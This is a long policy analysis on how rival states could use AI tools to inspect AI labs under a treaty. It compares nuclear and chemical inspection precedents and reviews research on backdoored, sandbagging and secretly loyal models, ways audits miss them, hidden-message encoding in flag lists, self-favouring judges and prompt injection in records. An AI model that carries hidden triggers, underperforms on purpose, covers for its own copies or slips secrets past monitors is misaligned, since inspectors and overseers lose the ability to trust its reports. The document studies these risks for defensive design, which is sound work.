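Existing arms control bodies separate the people who collect evidence from those who rule on it. IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material, compare it with what the state has declared and check the layout of facilities. Under the agency's statute, they report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states. The Board decides whether a violation has occurred and can refer it to the UN Security Council. In June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

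At the OPCW, any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another, although Scher notes that none has done so yet. The host has no right to refuse. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The inspectors report their factual findings, and the host sees a draft before the report is final. The Council then considers whether the host broke the convention.

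The draft agreement gives an accused state much more power. Its Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would approve challenge inspections and act only by consensus. As Article III stands, either country could block an inspection of its own labs. Both could still gather intelligence and reach their own conclusions, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their missile treaties. Baker writes that on-site inspections under those treaties mostly involved simple measurement. Rivals who can agree on a missile count may still disagree about whether a transcript shows human direction.

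### How a host could contest a flag

The host needs a chance to answer a flag before the flag reaches a council. The inspecting party could hand over the flagged record, the criterion it seemed to violate, and the exact version of the tool and its prompt. The host could then rerun the tool to see whether the flag comes up again, and supply context, such as a chat message in which a researcher planned the experiment. If the message contained trade secrets, the host could show it to a small joint panel instead of the whole inspection team.

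The inspecting party may not want to reveal its prompts, because a host that knows them can learn to avoid detection. Lawyers in Ontario have a similar worry, since prompts can reveal their strategy. Wilbur reports Lauwers as saying that a court won't force lawyers to disclose their prompts but may refuse to admit the evidence if they don't. A treaty could likewise let inspectors keep their prompts secret while searching for leads, but require them to disclose the relevant ones if they want to use the tool's output against the host.

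Next, one expert from each side could read the record and the host's reply without seeing the tool's verdict. If both thought the explanation was sound, they could close the case. If they disagreed about the facts, they could request more records, with a deadline of a few days so that the host couldn't finish the experiment during the dispute.

More records might not settle a dispute over the daily batch, because both experts could agree that a person approved 40 experiments in three minutes and still disagree about what the treaty means. The parties would have to settle that themselves. Inspectors could then add the ruling to the tool's criteria and apply it to later batches.

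## What can go wrong when a party to the treaty built the model

A ruling on the daily batch helps only if the tool applies it the same way at every lab. If one party to the treaty built the tool's model, the other side has reason to doubt that the tool will do so.

### Whose model to use

Inspectors have five main choices, and each gives somebody a reason to object.

| Who built the model | What the host would fear | What the inspecting party would fear |
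|---|---|---|
| The host lab | Very little, since the model already handles its files | The lab has trained or configured the tool to overlook violations |
| The inspecting state | The tool searches for more than the treaty allows, or its reports carry secrets out | Mistakes on unfamiliar records, and tampering if the tool runs on the host's machines |
| A third country | Secrets reach the third country or its allies | The maker leans towards the host, or the tool is too weak |
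| Anyone who has published the weights | Inspectors alter the model to widen the search | The maker is a company in the host's country, or the host practises against its own copy |
| Both sides together | The other side's engineers have hidden a wider search in it | The other side's engineers have hidden a blind spot in it |

AI Frontiers suggests the host lab's own model as one option, and it would be the easiest to start with. Using it exposes no new secrets, and it may recognise code names that an outsider would not. But the lab decides how to train the model and set it up, and copies of it may have done much of the research that inspectors are checking.

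If the inspecting state built the model, the host may worry that it will leak secrets. A tool that reads every chat message for signs of human direction also reads about training methods and customers. The host could insist that the tool report only a bare list of flagged records, but even that list could contain a hidden message. The choice of which 500 records to flag out of 10 million could in principle encode nearly 1,000 characters of secret text for someone who knew the code.

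Anyone can run an open-weight model, because its maker has published its weights, the numbers that training produces. Inspectors can therefore use one without the maker's cooperation. But the maker still trained the model, and several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Inspectors at a Chinese lab who choose an open-weight model might be using one built by a company under the host's jurisdiction.

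A neutral model may also be less accurate, because most of the strongest models come from labs that a treaty would probably cover. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. The gap varied by task. DeepSeek scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96% on a set of hard science questions, but 44% to the OpenAI model's 78% on a test of rewriting programs in another language.

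*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar gap on long tasks. In a 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

None of these tests involved reviewing records. They suggest that a neutral model might be able to do a first screening, since even GPT-4.1-mini did well in the StepShield test. They also suggest that it would do worse at following one project through job records, code and chat.

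### Backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only when a trigger is present. A sifting tool with a backdoor would discard a record when the trigger was present, which might be a project name in a configuration file. At the invented lab, such a tool could find 95% of all other violations and pass every test with mock projects, but still discard all 50 transcripts from the project it was trained to hide. An elusion test of a few thousand discarded transcripts would almost certainly miss those 50.

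Anthropic researchers demonstrated the basic problem in the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*. Their model behaved normally until a particular marker appeared in the prompt, and a range of safety training methods failed to remove the behaviour, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). Training a model against its bad behaviour can even teach it to hide the trigger better (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026).

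An outsider can plant a backdoor too. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the finished model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. The number needed did not grow with model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

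Producing gibberish is much simpler than overlooking violations of a treaty rule, and leading models are far larger than these. The number 250 also matters little for a dishonest maker, which controls all the training data and can use as many examples as it likes. It matters more for an honest maker, because a host could try to poison the inspecting state's model by putting documents on the public web before training begins. AI Frontiers lists data poisoning among the ways one state could sabotage another's AI development.

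A maker with a stake in the inspection might prefer a more flexible kind of backdoor. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. They did this in about 70% of suitable conversations and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

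Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the loyalty by questioning the models and giving them the start of a confession. None of these methods worked until the auditors knew which politician to ask about, and even then the best one succeeded in only 17% of attempts. Treaty inspectors would know whom to suspect, because a tool's loyalty would most likely be to its maker or its maker's government, but that kind of knowledge helped only a little in this experiment.

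Checking the training data worked better. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked out planted examples even when they were a small share of the data, though less precisely as the share fell. Inspectors could do the same if the maker showed them all of its training data, but a leading lab would be especially reluctant to share that.

### What inspectors can learn from open weights

Inspectors who have a model's weights can run it on machines they trust, test it as often as they like, look at its internal activity, retrain it, and make sure it doesn't change during the inspection. These are large advantages over access only through its maker's servers, but they don't let inspectors prove that the model has no backdoor.

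The US intelligence research agency IARPA spent several years on this problem. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main approaches. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights, and it gets much worse as models grow. The other works backwards to find an input that triggers the bad behaviour. It did better on larger models but takes a lot of computing, and the number of possible triggers in language is vast, since three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form 125 trillion sequences. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge, and there is also no solution yet for completely removing a known backdoor.

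Researchers have found that models pick up exploitable weaknesses from their training data without anyone planting them. So if inspectors discovered that a host's model overlooked certain transcripts, the host could plausibly call it an accident.

Microsoft's scanner narrows the search for triggers. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and the scanner prompts a model to reproduce them. It then looks for recurring strings and checks whether these take over the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters and reports a low false-positive rate. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the method offers no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

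Microsoft reports that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, as it would if a backdoor made a sifting tool answer "not relevant". But a tool without a backdoor would also give that answer for nearly every transcript, so the backdoor's output might not stand out.

A maker could also test its backdoor against any published scanner and adjust it until the scanner missed it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found part of the trigger in all 14 of the ordinary backdoors tested by reading the weights of two small models, but the method's selection rule failed when the attacker had trained the model to defeat it. Other scanners have trouble ruling out backdoors in clean models. The scanner in Tanveer's (2026) *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* correctly identified four of five backdoored models but rated the fifth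 and all 17 clean models "suspicious".

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest that more closely resembles a treaty dispute. One team trained five models. Two were trained to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three had odd habits that didn't affect their scores. A second team, which could inspect the models' internal activity, had up to 160 person-hours to work out which models were underperforming. It missed one of the two and wrongly flagged all three of the others. With up to 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, it still got three of the five wrong.

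The underperformers were hardest to catch when they had learned to imitate a weaker model. A sabotaged sifting tool might likewise look like a mediocre one, and inspectors already expect a tool to miss some violations.

Retraining the underperformers on just one correct answer from the test restored their full ability, but training them on other tasks didn't. Inspectors could retrain a sifting tool on mock violations before using it, but it is unclear whether this would remove a blind spot for real ones. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be unusually easy to restore.

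Comparing the suspect model with a clean one looks more promising. Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean model to copy the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for new prompts on which the two still differ. The clean model never learned the hidden behaviour, so the differences are large for the trigger and for prompts on similar subjects. The method ranked such prompts near the top for several kinds of backdoor, and an attacker who knew about it couldn't hide the difference without weakening the backdoor. The method still requires a reference model that both sides accept as clean.

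Generic test prompts might not include a trigger such as an internal project name. But inspectors have the lab's records, and if a trigger is in use, some of those records contain it. Inspectors could therefore look for unusual activity inside the tool as it reads the records. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests a method of this kind, which detected triggered inputs almost perfectly, even in a model designed to evade older detectors. Nobody has tried the method on a sifting tool reading millions of long transcripts, where even a tiny false-alarm rate would flag many records by mistake.

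### National slant

A model may treat two countries' labs differently even if nobody intended it to. In *It's the humans, not the data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven small models from American, French and Chinese developers before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They gave the models descriptions of invented disputes, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably.

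Post-training moved six of the seven models in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country. Qwen 2.5 changed most, from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. This is weak evidence of a general rule, because coin flips would give a result at least this lopsided one time in eight, and the other three Chinese models ended up close to neutral or slightly against China.

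A model's leaning can also depend on which government is said to support a proposal. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four models identical economic and security policies and varied only the government named as the supporter. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini rated policies much lower when China or Russia was named. DeepSeek mostly did not, but it also penalised China and Russia when asked for a short justification with each score.

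In a larger study, *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) found that bias did not depend on the developer's country. They sent requests for help with gaining or removing power to 12 American and 12 Chinese models. Both groups were more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help American users take power from others. When the researchers swapped the American and Chinese sides in a request, average refusal rates changed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

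CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, found that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7% in English. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that CAISI also found DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did. CAISI isn't a neutral judge. When NIST, its parent body, published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they made clear that "American AI dominates".

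Political cues can affect a model's technical work as well as its answers about Taiwan or Tibet, so they could matter even in a search of job records. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote secure payment software, but produced code with severe security flaws when the researchers added that the customer was a financial institution in Tibet. According to Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*, the model wrote vulnerable code in about 19% of neutral tests and 27.2% of tests that mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that CrowdStrike's researchers doubted the effect was deliberate and thought it might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese content rules.

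Running a model on one's own machines doesn't remove the slant. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1's answers were still censored when researchers ran it on their own machines. Further training sometimes helps. MPF's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a model derived from DeepSeek whose answers acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs, which the original model's answers had denied.

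None of these studies tested whether a model judges the same lab record differently under two national labels. It would be inexpensive to test this by changing the company and staff names in a few thousand transcripts and seeing whether the flags change. Small differences would matter at this scale. If the 1.7-point gap from PowerBench carried over to flags, it would amount to 170,000 of the invented lab's transcripts. A national slant would probably do the most harm in cases that call for judgement, such as deciding whether three minutes of approval count as human direction.

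### Models that review their own family's work

If inspectors use the host lab's model, it will read transcripts that earlier versions or copies of itself produced, and it may favour them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that graded answers to medical questions ranked its own answers higher than outside models ranked them. Hiding each answer's source removed only about 8% of the bias, so deleting model names from transcripts might not help much.

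Other results are mixed. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that Gemma and Llama models slightly favoured smaller models from their own families, by 3.8% and 2.6%, while Qwen was 2.8% harsher on smaller Qwen models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that a model may prefer its family's answers because they are better. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) corrected for this and found no favouritism. *CAREBench* (2026), which tested child safety, may be the closest to an inspection because its judges looked for failures. It found no strong tendency for models to excuse their own family.

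How inspectors ask for the review may matter more. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same actions both when a user presented them in a new conversation and when they appeared as something the model had just done. Models often rated an action as safer and more correct when it appeared to be their own. In one set of tests, this made them five times as likely to approve insecure code. In an extreme case, a Claude model rated the risk of leaking confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 when a user presented the leak, but 0 when the leak appeared to be its own action.

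The bias also made models worse at recognising their own mistakes. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated working code from broken code, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.99 when the model rated the code in a new conversation and 0.89 when it rated the code in the same response that produced it. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference.

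Inspectors can avoid most of this leniency by starting a new session for every review and never asking an agent to assess its own work at the end of a task. They should also give little weight to results a lab reports from its agents' self-checks. These precautions deal with accidental leniency, but they would not stop copies of a model from deliberately covering for one another, a possibility that Khullar and colleagues mention but did not test.

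### Control over settings and updates

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change the model without changing its name. The company can rewrite the instructions it adds to every request, adjust the filters, cut the time the model spends reasoning, or substitute a newer version. Researchers have studied this less than the other three problems, and there is little direct evidence.

When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, they compared it with American models whose makers keep the weights private. They ran the American models with certain safeguards turned off so that the models would refuse less. The public versions have those safeguards turned on, so they behave differently. There was nothing improper about this, but it shows how much a model's behaviour depends on settings that an ordinary user can't see. In an inspection, one such safeguard could block the transcripts that matter,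 as Anthropic's filters did in the audit of simulated office work.

Access through someone else's servers can also limit testing. The two institutes evaluated Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights, and they ran only some of their cyber tests because of how it was hosted. CAISI had more freedom with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it ran on rented chips. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a configuration error. It then found the model did about as well as American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but worse on several that DeepSeek left out.

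These cases don't involve a maker secretly changing a model to mislead an evaluator, so we can only infer what a maker could do in an inspection. It could add one line to the standing instructions so that the tool treats any approval by a person as human direction. This would not require a sophisticated backdoor, and the scanners would find nothing because the weights would be unchanged.

With open weights, inspectors can write the instructions themselves and compare the file's hash with that of the version they tested. But models improve quickly, so a frozen tool that was eight months behind at the start would fall further behind. If inspectors found that it overlooked a certain kind of transcript, they might need a new version from the maker, and they would have to repeat all their tests on it before trusting it.

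## How rival states could agree on a tool

A government can test each new version of a tool and decide for itself whether to trust it, but using the tool in a treaty inspection requires the consent of both governments, because the tool reads the host's secrets and the inspecting party relies on its results.

Arms control specialists have separate terms for what each side wants from an inspection device. Authentication gives the inspecting party confidence that the device reports accurately and that nobody has altered or replaced it. Certification gives the host confidence that the device is safe to use and won't reveal secrets. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2017) gives both definitions in a report on 15 years of joint research with the United Kingdom.

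Measures that reassure one side tend to alarm the other. If inspectors bring a search tool on a sealed computer, the seal helps them trust the results, but the host can't see what else the computer is recording. If the host opens the computer to check, the inspectors can't be sure it hasn't been altered. The tool's output causes a similar conflict. If the tool gave a page of reasoning for each record it flagged, inspectors could catch mistakes more easily, but the reasoning would also describe the lab's research. A yes or no answer would protect the research but leave inspectors almost nothing to check.

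The British and American researchers came to favour developing equipment jointly, so that both sides know the design from the start. In 2013 they began work on a radiation monitor that a host could certify and an inspecting party could authenticate. Rivals would find joint development harder. A 1958 agreement lets Britain and the United States share classified nuclear information, so they could test equipment on real warheads without worrying about what a faulty device might leak. Even between these allies, minor issues during a 2002 practice visit to a British weapons site "escalated into disagreement and mistrust" before the teams began to compromise.

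### Equipment for chemical inspections

Rival states already let OPCW inspectors bring computers and analysis software into their chemical plants. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the member states approve a list of equipment, and the OPCW keeps this equipment, calibrates it and protects it against alteration. A host can't refuse approved equipment that the inspectors need, but it may examine the equipment on arrival, with inspectors present, and reject anything that doesn't match the approved description or lacks the right identification.

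Hosts can also study the equipment long before an inspection. According to the OPCW's *Information for Familiarisation Purposes for National Authorities of States Parties* (2016), a state that was denied the chance to study an item may ban it from its territory. The equivalent for a sifting tool would be giving the host a copy of the program, but the host could then practise getting records past it.

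The convention offers a precedent for software as well. Inspectors analyse samples with a machine that separates a mixture into its chemicals and identifies each by the masses of its fragments. Because the full results could reveal a company's trade secrets, the commission that prepared for the convention required equipment that could record the relevant chemicals and suppress everything else, as *A data analysis routine to protect confidential information during GC-MS analysis* reports.

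NIST began developing a suitable program, AMDIS, in 1995 with support from a US defence agency. Mallard, Stein and Toropov explain that AMDIS works without input from an analyst to protect sensitive information. According to the OPCW, some companies also require a "restricted" mode, in which inspectors can't compare a sample with general chemical libraries. The OPCW acknowledges that this may prevent its chemists from fully identifying what a sample contains.

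The member states thus accepted software that one of them had made, which is encouraging for a sifting tool. But AMDIS is used for a narrow task, matching samples to reference patterns in the OPCW's database, which covers about 5,000 listed chemicals. A suspicious government can test the program by preparing a known chemical and seeing whether the program identifies it. There is no such reference pattern for an experiment that lacked human direction.

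The OPCW's sampling procedure would be easier to copy. Inspectors divide each sample into eight parts and give one to the host. They use two on site and keep five in case the sample needs off-site testing, which at least two independent laboratories would do. At an AI lab, inspectors could similarly seal two copies of the disputed records, leave one with the host, and have separate teams review the other with different models.

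### Information barriers

Measuring a warhead's radiation can confirm that it is real, but can also reveal its design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and displays only a pass or a fail. The UK government says both parties need "full trust and confidence" in how the barrier operates.

Britain and Norway began developing an inspection tool together in 2007. A United Nations (2010) working paper describes it as "robust, simple and relatively inexpensive". Inspectors would use it to check whether a sealed container held an item covered by a treaty, according to NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research institute. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and Britain could not show it any weapon secrets, so the teams used radioactive cobalt in place of weapons material. In mock inspections, Norway first played a nuclear-armed host, and then the two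 countries swapped roles.

Rivals could develop a sifting tool in the same way, using transcripts from an open-source project that both sides can read. It might also help if the governments took turns as host, because each would then have to certify a tool as well as authenticate one.

Nobody has found a way to prove that even simple electronic devices have no hidden functions. An early American system called CIVET ran open code on a simple processor and encrypted its stored radiation patterns so that neither side could read or change them alone. But three decades of research have produced no mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely minimal chips, according to Cankaya's working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, which proposes recording a lab's network traffic. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities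 in an electronic system". In one demonstration, researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

Experts can read the code of an information barrier used in nuclear inspections line by line, but they can't check a language model's billions of weights this way, and no test can yet rule out a backdoor. If states want to follow the nuclear precedent, they should trust something small enough to check, such as a short program that keeps the model inside the room and lets only a yes, a no or a record number out.

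### Lawsuits and regulators

Opponents in American lawsuits sometimes agree on how software will search one side's files. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), women who had worked for a public relations firm sued it and its parent company for sex discrimination, and the search covered about 3 million emails. The two sides accepted machine-learning review in principle but disagreed about the details. Judge Andrew Peck approved a protocol, in the first US court decision to approve the method.

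The firm's lawyers would label a random sample of 2,399 emails, enough to estimate the share of relevant emails to within two percentage points. They would show the plaintiffs both the emails and the labels, except for legally privileged material. They would then train the software over seven rounds. Finally, they would run an elusion test, reading another 2,399 of the emails the software had discarded. The firm wanted to limit human review to the 40,000 highest-ranked emails, but Peck refused to set a limit before seeing the results.

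Treaty parties could copy the exchange of labels used in the lawsuit. If inspectors saw how the host's experts had labelled a sample of transcripts, they could object to a misreading of the rule before the full search began. But when the plaintiffs later attacked the protocol as unreliable, another judge had to settle the dispute, and rival states have no judge above them.

American courts usually let the party that holds the files decide how to search them. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), the judge declined to make the city use machine learning, although the employee suing it had asked for this. Courts can defer to the party with the files because they can punish it for hiding documents. Treaty inspectors would have less power over the host, so they would need more control over the search.

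A regulator with legal power over a firm can choose its tools without the firm's consent. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration uses AI to pick low-risk facilities for one-day inspections, and had completed 46 of them when it announced the pilot, BioSpace reports. Inspectors extended a visit if they found something significant.

A treaty body could use any model it wanted to decide which lab to visit, as long as the model worked only from information the body already had. It would need the host's agreement to have a tool read the host's files or to use a tool's output as evidence against the host.

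### A possible procedure

The parties could agree on the criteria and the permitted questions before choosing a model. For the invented rule, inspectors might ask whether an agent launched a job and whether a person's instructions described the experiment, but not what the experiment found. The parties could handle disputed prompts the way the Chemical Weapons Convention handles disputed questions to a host's staff. Under the Convention, the host may object that a question is irrelevant. If the lead inspector insists, the host receives the question in writing, and the inspectors may note any refusal in their report.

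Next, they would commit to one version of the tool. Each side would keep a hash of the weights, prompt and surrounding code, so that either could later show whether anything had changed. They would also need to record how the tool runs, because the same model can give slightly different output on different hardware. Cankaya lists the details needed to reproduce a run exactly, including the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. Without these details, a host might rerun the tool, fail to reproduce a flag and dismiss the flag as a malfunction.

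The parties would then test this version on sample records. Mallard notes in *Possible False Positive Identifications in Gas Chromatography/Mass Spectrometry (GC/MS) Analysis* that nobody could evaluate the risk of false identifications in chemical inspections until the official database, instrument and software were in place. A sifting tool's false-alarm rate also depends on its final version and the records it reads. The trial could include labs in both countries, with company and staff names swapped in some records to check whether the tool favors either country.

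To measure recall, the parties would need to plant known violations. Each side could write 150 mock projects and mix them into a copy of the host's records. If the tool found 270 of the 300, its recall on projects like these would be about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 93%. Both sides should contribute, because the host might write projects that are easy to find, while the inspecting party might write ones that look out of place among the lab's real work. They should also leave a sealed list of the planted records with a neutral state, so that a host caught running a forbidden experiment couldn't claim it was part of the test.

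During the inspection, each side could run its own model on the same records in a sealed room at the lab. The inspecting party could then rely on a model it had chosen, and the host would only need to be sure that the model couldn't leak anything, not that it was honest. Rivals can probably agree more easily on how to confine a model than on whether to trust it.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes a very strict form of confinement. An AI auditor reads private files, and an outside party may ask it a limited number of questions. The auditor can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most log₂(4) = 2 bits of information, so 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits, too few to leak a typical 256-bit encryption key, let alone a model's weights.

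Inspectors could still learn a lot from 40 questions. If one of the lab's 10 million transcripts showed a violation, they could find it with 24 yes-or-no questions, each asking whether it was in a particular half of the remaining transcripts, since 2²⁴ is about 17 million. They could then ask the host to show them that transcript. This search would work only if a tool had already read the whole collection and kept its results inside the room. Rowstron suggests limiting the auditor to about 50 file requests per question.

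Rowstron tested the system on the published code for 21 computer science papers. When the questioner had the wrong paper, the system correctly answered every time that the code did not implement it. It was less consistent on three questions that were more subjective, such as whether the code was of production quality. Of the 63 answers to these questions, 18 changed between the run with the right papers and the run with the wrong ones, although the code was the same. Treaty parties would therefore do better to permit only factual questions. The test only simulated the secure hardware, and it sent file contents to a Google model on outside servers, which a host would be unlikely to allow.

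Finally, the parties need a rule for when their models disagree. One expert from each side could read any record that either model flags. This would be better than requiring both models to flag a record before anyone could read it, which would let the host use its model to block every accusation.

### How much a second model helps

Suppose 1,000 of the invented lab's transcripts show violations and each of two models misses 10% of them. If their errors are independent, both models miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the violations, or 10 transcripts. If they miss exactly the same transcripts, both miss 100, and the second model adds nothing. The real number is probably somewhere in between. For example, if half of each model's misses were transcripts that neither model could recognise, and the rest were independent, the two together would miss about 53.

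Agreement between the models can be misleading. If each model finds 900 of the 1,000 violations and their errors are independent, they will disagree about 180 violations and both miss about 10. If their errors are fully shared, they will find the same 900 and both miss the other 100. Inspectors can use the planted violations to tell these cases apart. Out of 300 planted projects, about 3 would escape both models if their errors were independent, and 30 would if their errors were fully shared.

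Models from rival countries are unlikely to share a deliberate blind spot, since neither maker would want to help the other cheat. But they could easily share unintentional errors, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. Both models would also search the same records, and if the host's logs don't link a job to the agent that launched it, even a better model may not be able to make that link.

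Using two models also gives people more to read. If each model wrongly flags 1,000 transcripts, people have to check 1,000 to 2,000 false alarms, which would take 170 to 330 hours at ten minutes each.

### Computers that both sides could accept

A rival might have tampered with the hardware that runs the models in the sealed room. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) suggests using a model as a trusted third party that sees both sides' secrets and reveals only the answer they have agreed to share. In its simplest example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth. They agree on a model, a prompt, the permitted inputs (two numbers) and the permitted outputs ("first" or "second").

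Cryptography can already solve the millionaires' problem, but a model could also handle questions that are hard to turn into a formula, such as whether a person directed an experiment. The parties would have to trust that the model keeps no memory between uses, that information moves only along agreed routes, and that the model is capable and honest. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that this gives weaker guarantees than cryptography. They also assume that someone has vetted the model and found no backdoors, and rival states would find it very hard to agree on that.

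*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, September 2026) presented the first working version. It runs a language model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that hides its data from the machine's owner and can sign a statement identifying the program it is running. Extra training discourages the model from repeating sensitive text, and a monitor rewrites answers that would reveal that text through paraphrase.

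All parties have to trust the chip's maker, such as Intel or Nvidia, because the signed statement relies on the maker's key. A Chinese host would therefore have to trust an American company. Duddu and He also leave side-channel attacks out of their security claims. In these attacks, someone works out secrets from indirect clues, such as how long a computation takes.

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) writes that this kind of hardware is probably good enough for commercial AI. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined have used it to show how organisations can inspect a piece of code together and then run it on each other's private data. But Harack thinks it might be "foolhardy" to assume the protection would hold if the United States or China tried hard to break it. For the most sensitive secrets, Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee.

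Cankaya's design places at least three computers in the host's data centre, cut off from outside networks. The host, the inspecting party and a third party each trust a different computer, so they do not need a chip that everyone trusts. Optical splitters send the same data to all of them, and no result leaves unless their outputs match. Both sides can inspect the splitters, which can be as simple as glass fibres fused together.

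This works only if each party trusts its own computer, the optical links and the guards who protect the equipment. The computers also must not share a weakness that would let an attacker compromise them all. A host could program its computer to reject every damaging result, but any disagreement would trigger an investigation. The inspecting party could also cause faults on purpose, because each one can leak a bit of information. This is another reason to agree on a normal rate of faults.

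The cross-check can expose a computer that someone has tampered with, but not a dishonest model. If all three computers run the same model and it has a blind spot, all three will give the same wrong answer. If each runs a different model, their answers will often differ for innocent reasons, so few results will be released. One solution would be to run the American model on all three computers, do the same with the Chinese model, and release both sets of results. Each side would then have to put its model's weights on a rival's computer. Leading labs would probably refuse, which would leave the parties with open-weight models.

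### Whether agreement would take too long

Negotiators could spend years on a tool while developers release new models every few months. In 2003, six years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, the OPCW reported that its members still had not agreed on some procedures for protecting samples sent to outside laboratories, "despite intense negotiation". Britain and the United States began work on their radiation monitor in 2013 and still had not demonstrated it in a nuclear weapons facility when NNSA described the project. If treaty parties spent three years approving one model, inspectors would have to use it on transcripts from agents three years more advanced.

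However, the OPCW can replace equipment quickly once its members have approved the type. They approved cameras as a category, and the OPCW notifies them of each new model it buys. It announced a GoPro camera on 13 June 2013, and inspectors could legally use it from 14 July. Parties to an AI treaty could negotiate the criteria, the planted violations and the limits on output once, and then, with a month's notice, accept any version of an AI model that passed the agreed test.

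A new language model could change the results of an inspection far more than a new camera would. The parties could run the old and new versions side by side for the first few inspections and have people examine the differences. They would also need to replace the planted violations regularly, because developers could train later models on any that had become known.

Cankaya proposes requiring the host to keep its records. An old tool would then do less harm, because inspectors could search the records again once they had a better tool. They might still find a violation too late to stop the lab from gaining a large lead.

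A single shared tool is most at risk of being out of date before the parties approve it. If each side brings its own model, it can update that model without needing its rival to trust the new version. The parties would still have to agree on the sealed room, which records the models may search and what may leave the room, but those rules wouldn't have to change with every new model. The host would also have to let a rival's model read its lab's most valuable research, and it might refuse however well the room was sealed.

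## Records written to mislead the tool

Even if a host lets a rival's model read everything, the host's own lab wrote what the model reads. A dishonest host could use this to defeat the tool in three ways. It could plant a prompt injection, which is text inside a document that a language model takes as an instruction. It could describe restricted research in words that make it look like ordinary work. Or it could produce so many harmless records that inspectors struggle to find the relevant ones. (Missing or false records are a different problem, because no reader, human or AI, can find what a lab never wrote down.)

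People reading the same records would have different weaknesses. Most would find an instruction addressed to an AI reviewer odd and wouldn't obey it. Misleading wording can fool both people and models, and a large volume of records slows people far more than it slows a tool.

### Instructions hidden in research papers

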